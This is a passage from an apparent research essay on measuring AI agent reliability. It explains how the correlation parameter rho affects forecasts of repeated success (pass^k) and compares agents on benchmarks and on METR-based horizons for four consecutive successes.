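Rho can change even when the logit rises steadily. If an agent succeeds 25% of the time on half the tasks and 95% of the time on the other half, the mean is 0.6 and rho is 0.51. Raising the logit by 2.5 on every task changes the success rates to 80% and 99.6%. The mean is then 0.9, but rho falls to 0.10 because the two rates are much closer together. If the agent instead learned to solve 90% of tasks every time and still always failed the rest, the mean would also be 0.9, but rho would be 1.

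The available comparisons mostly show rho rising with the mean success rate. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 had a much higher mean than GPT-4o and about twice its rho. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a higher mean than Kimi-K3 and a higher rho, about 0.76 compared with 0.50. These rho values come from beta distributions that match each agent's mean and its share of tasks solved in all 20 of 20 attempts. Milletarì and Kundu's fine-tuning raised the mean success rate but barely changed pass@20, which under a beta-binomial model implies that rho also rose.

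The means were below 0.7 in all these cases, and rho may behave differently when the mean is closer to 1. Without repeated runs of several generations of agents on the same tasks, it is reasonable to assume a rho of 0.5 for an agent with a mean of 0.9, and to try 0.2 and 0.8 as alternatives. The forecast of pass^8 would then be 76%, and the alternatives would give 61% and 85%, even if the mean is right.

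Researchers at Princeton are more pessimistic about reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) evaluated 15 AI models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows only small overall improvements over 24 months, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and hardly any on open-ended tasks. But the underlying metrics are designed to be independent of accuracy and cover robustness, calibration and safety as well as consistency, so they can stay flat while pass^k rises a lot. In the table, the chance of eight successes rises from 29% to 76% with no change in rho.

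### Horizons for four successes in a row

Researchers can also estimate a horizon for repeated success, the task length at which an agent succeeds on all four runs half the time. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) estimated this from METR's data in the preprint *The reliability gap*. On average, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the first release of the data and 2.39 times shorter in the second, which shares most of its tasks with the first.

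With METR's shared slope, the ratio would be 7.3 if all tasks of the same length had the same success rate, and 1 if agents always succeeded or always failed at each task. A beta-binomial model reproduces a ratio of about 2.4 when rho is about 0.6 among tasks of the same length.

If the ratio stays constant, the horizon for four successes doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. Zhao's estimates suggest the ratio may be smaller for stronger agents. Under the frailty model, the median for all 20 agents in the second release corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and the median for the ten strongest corresponds to 2.0. Zhao doesn't interpret this pattern, because it could result from where METR's tasks lie on each agent's curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, a ratio of 2.0 to 2.4 would put the horizon for four successes at about 11 to 14 hours.
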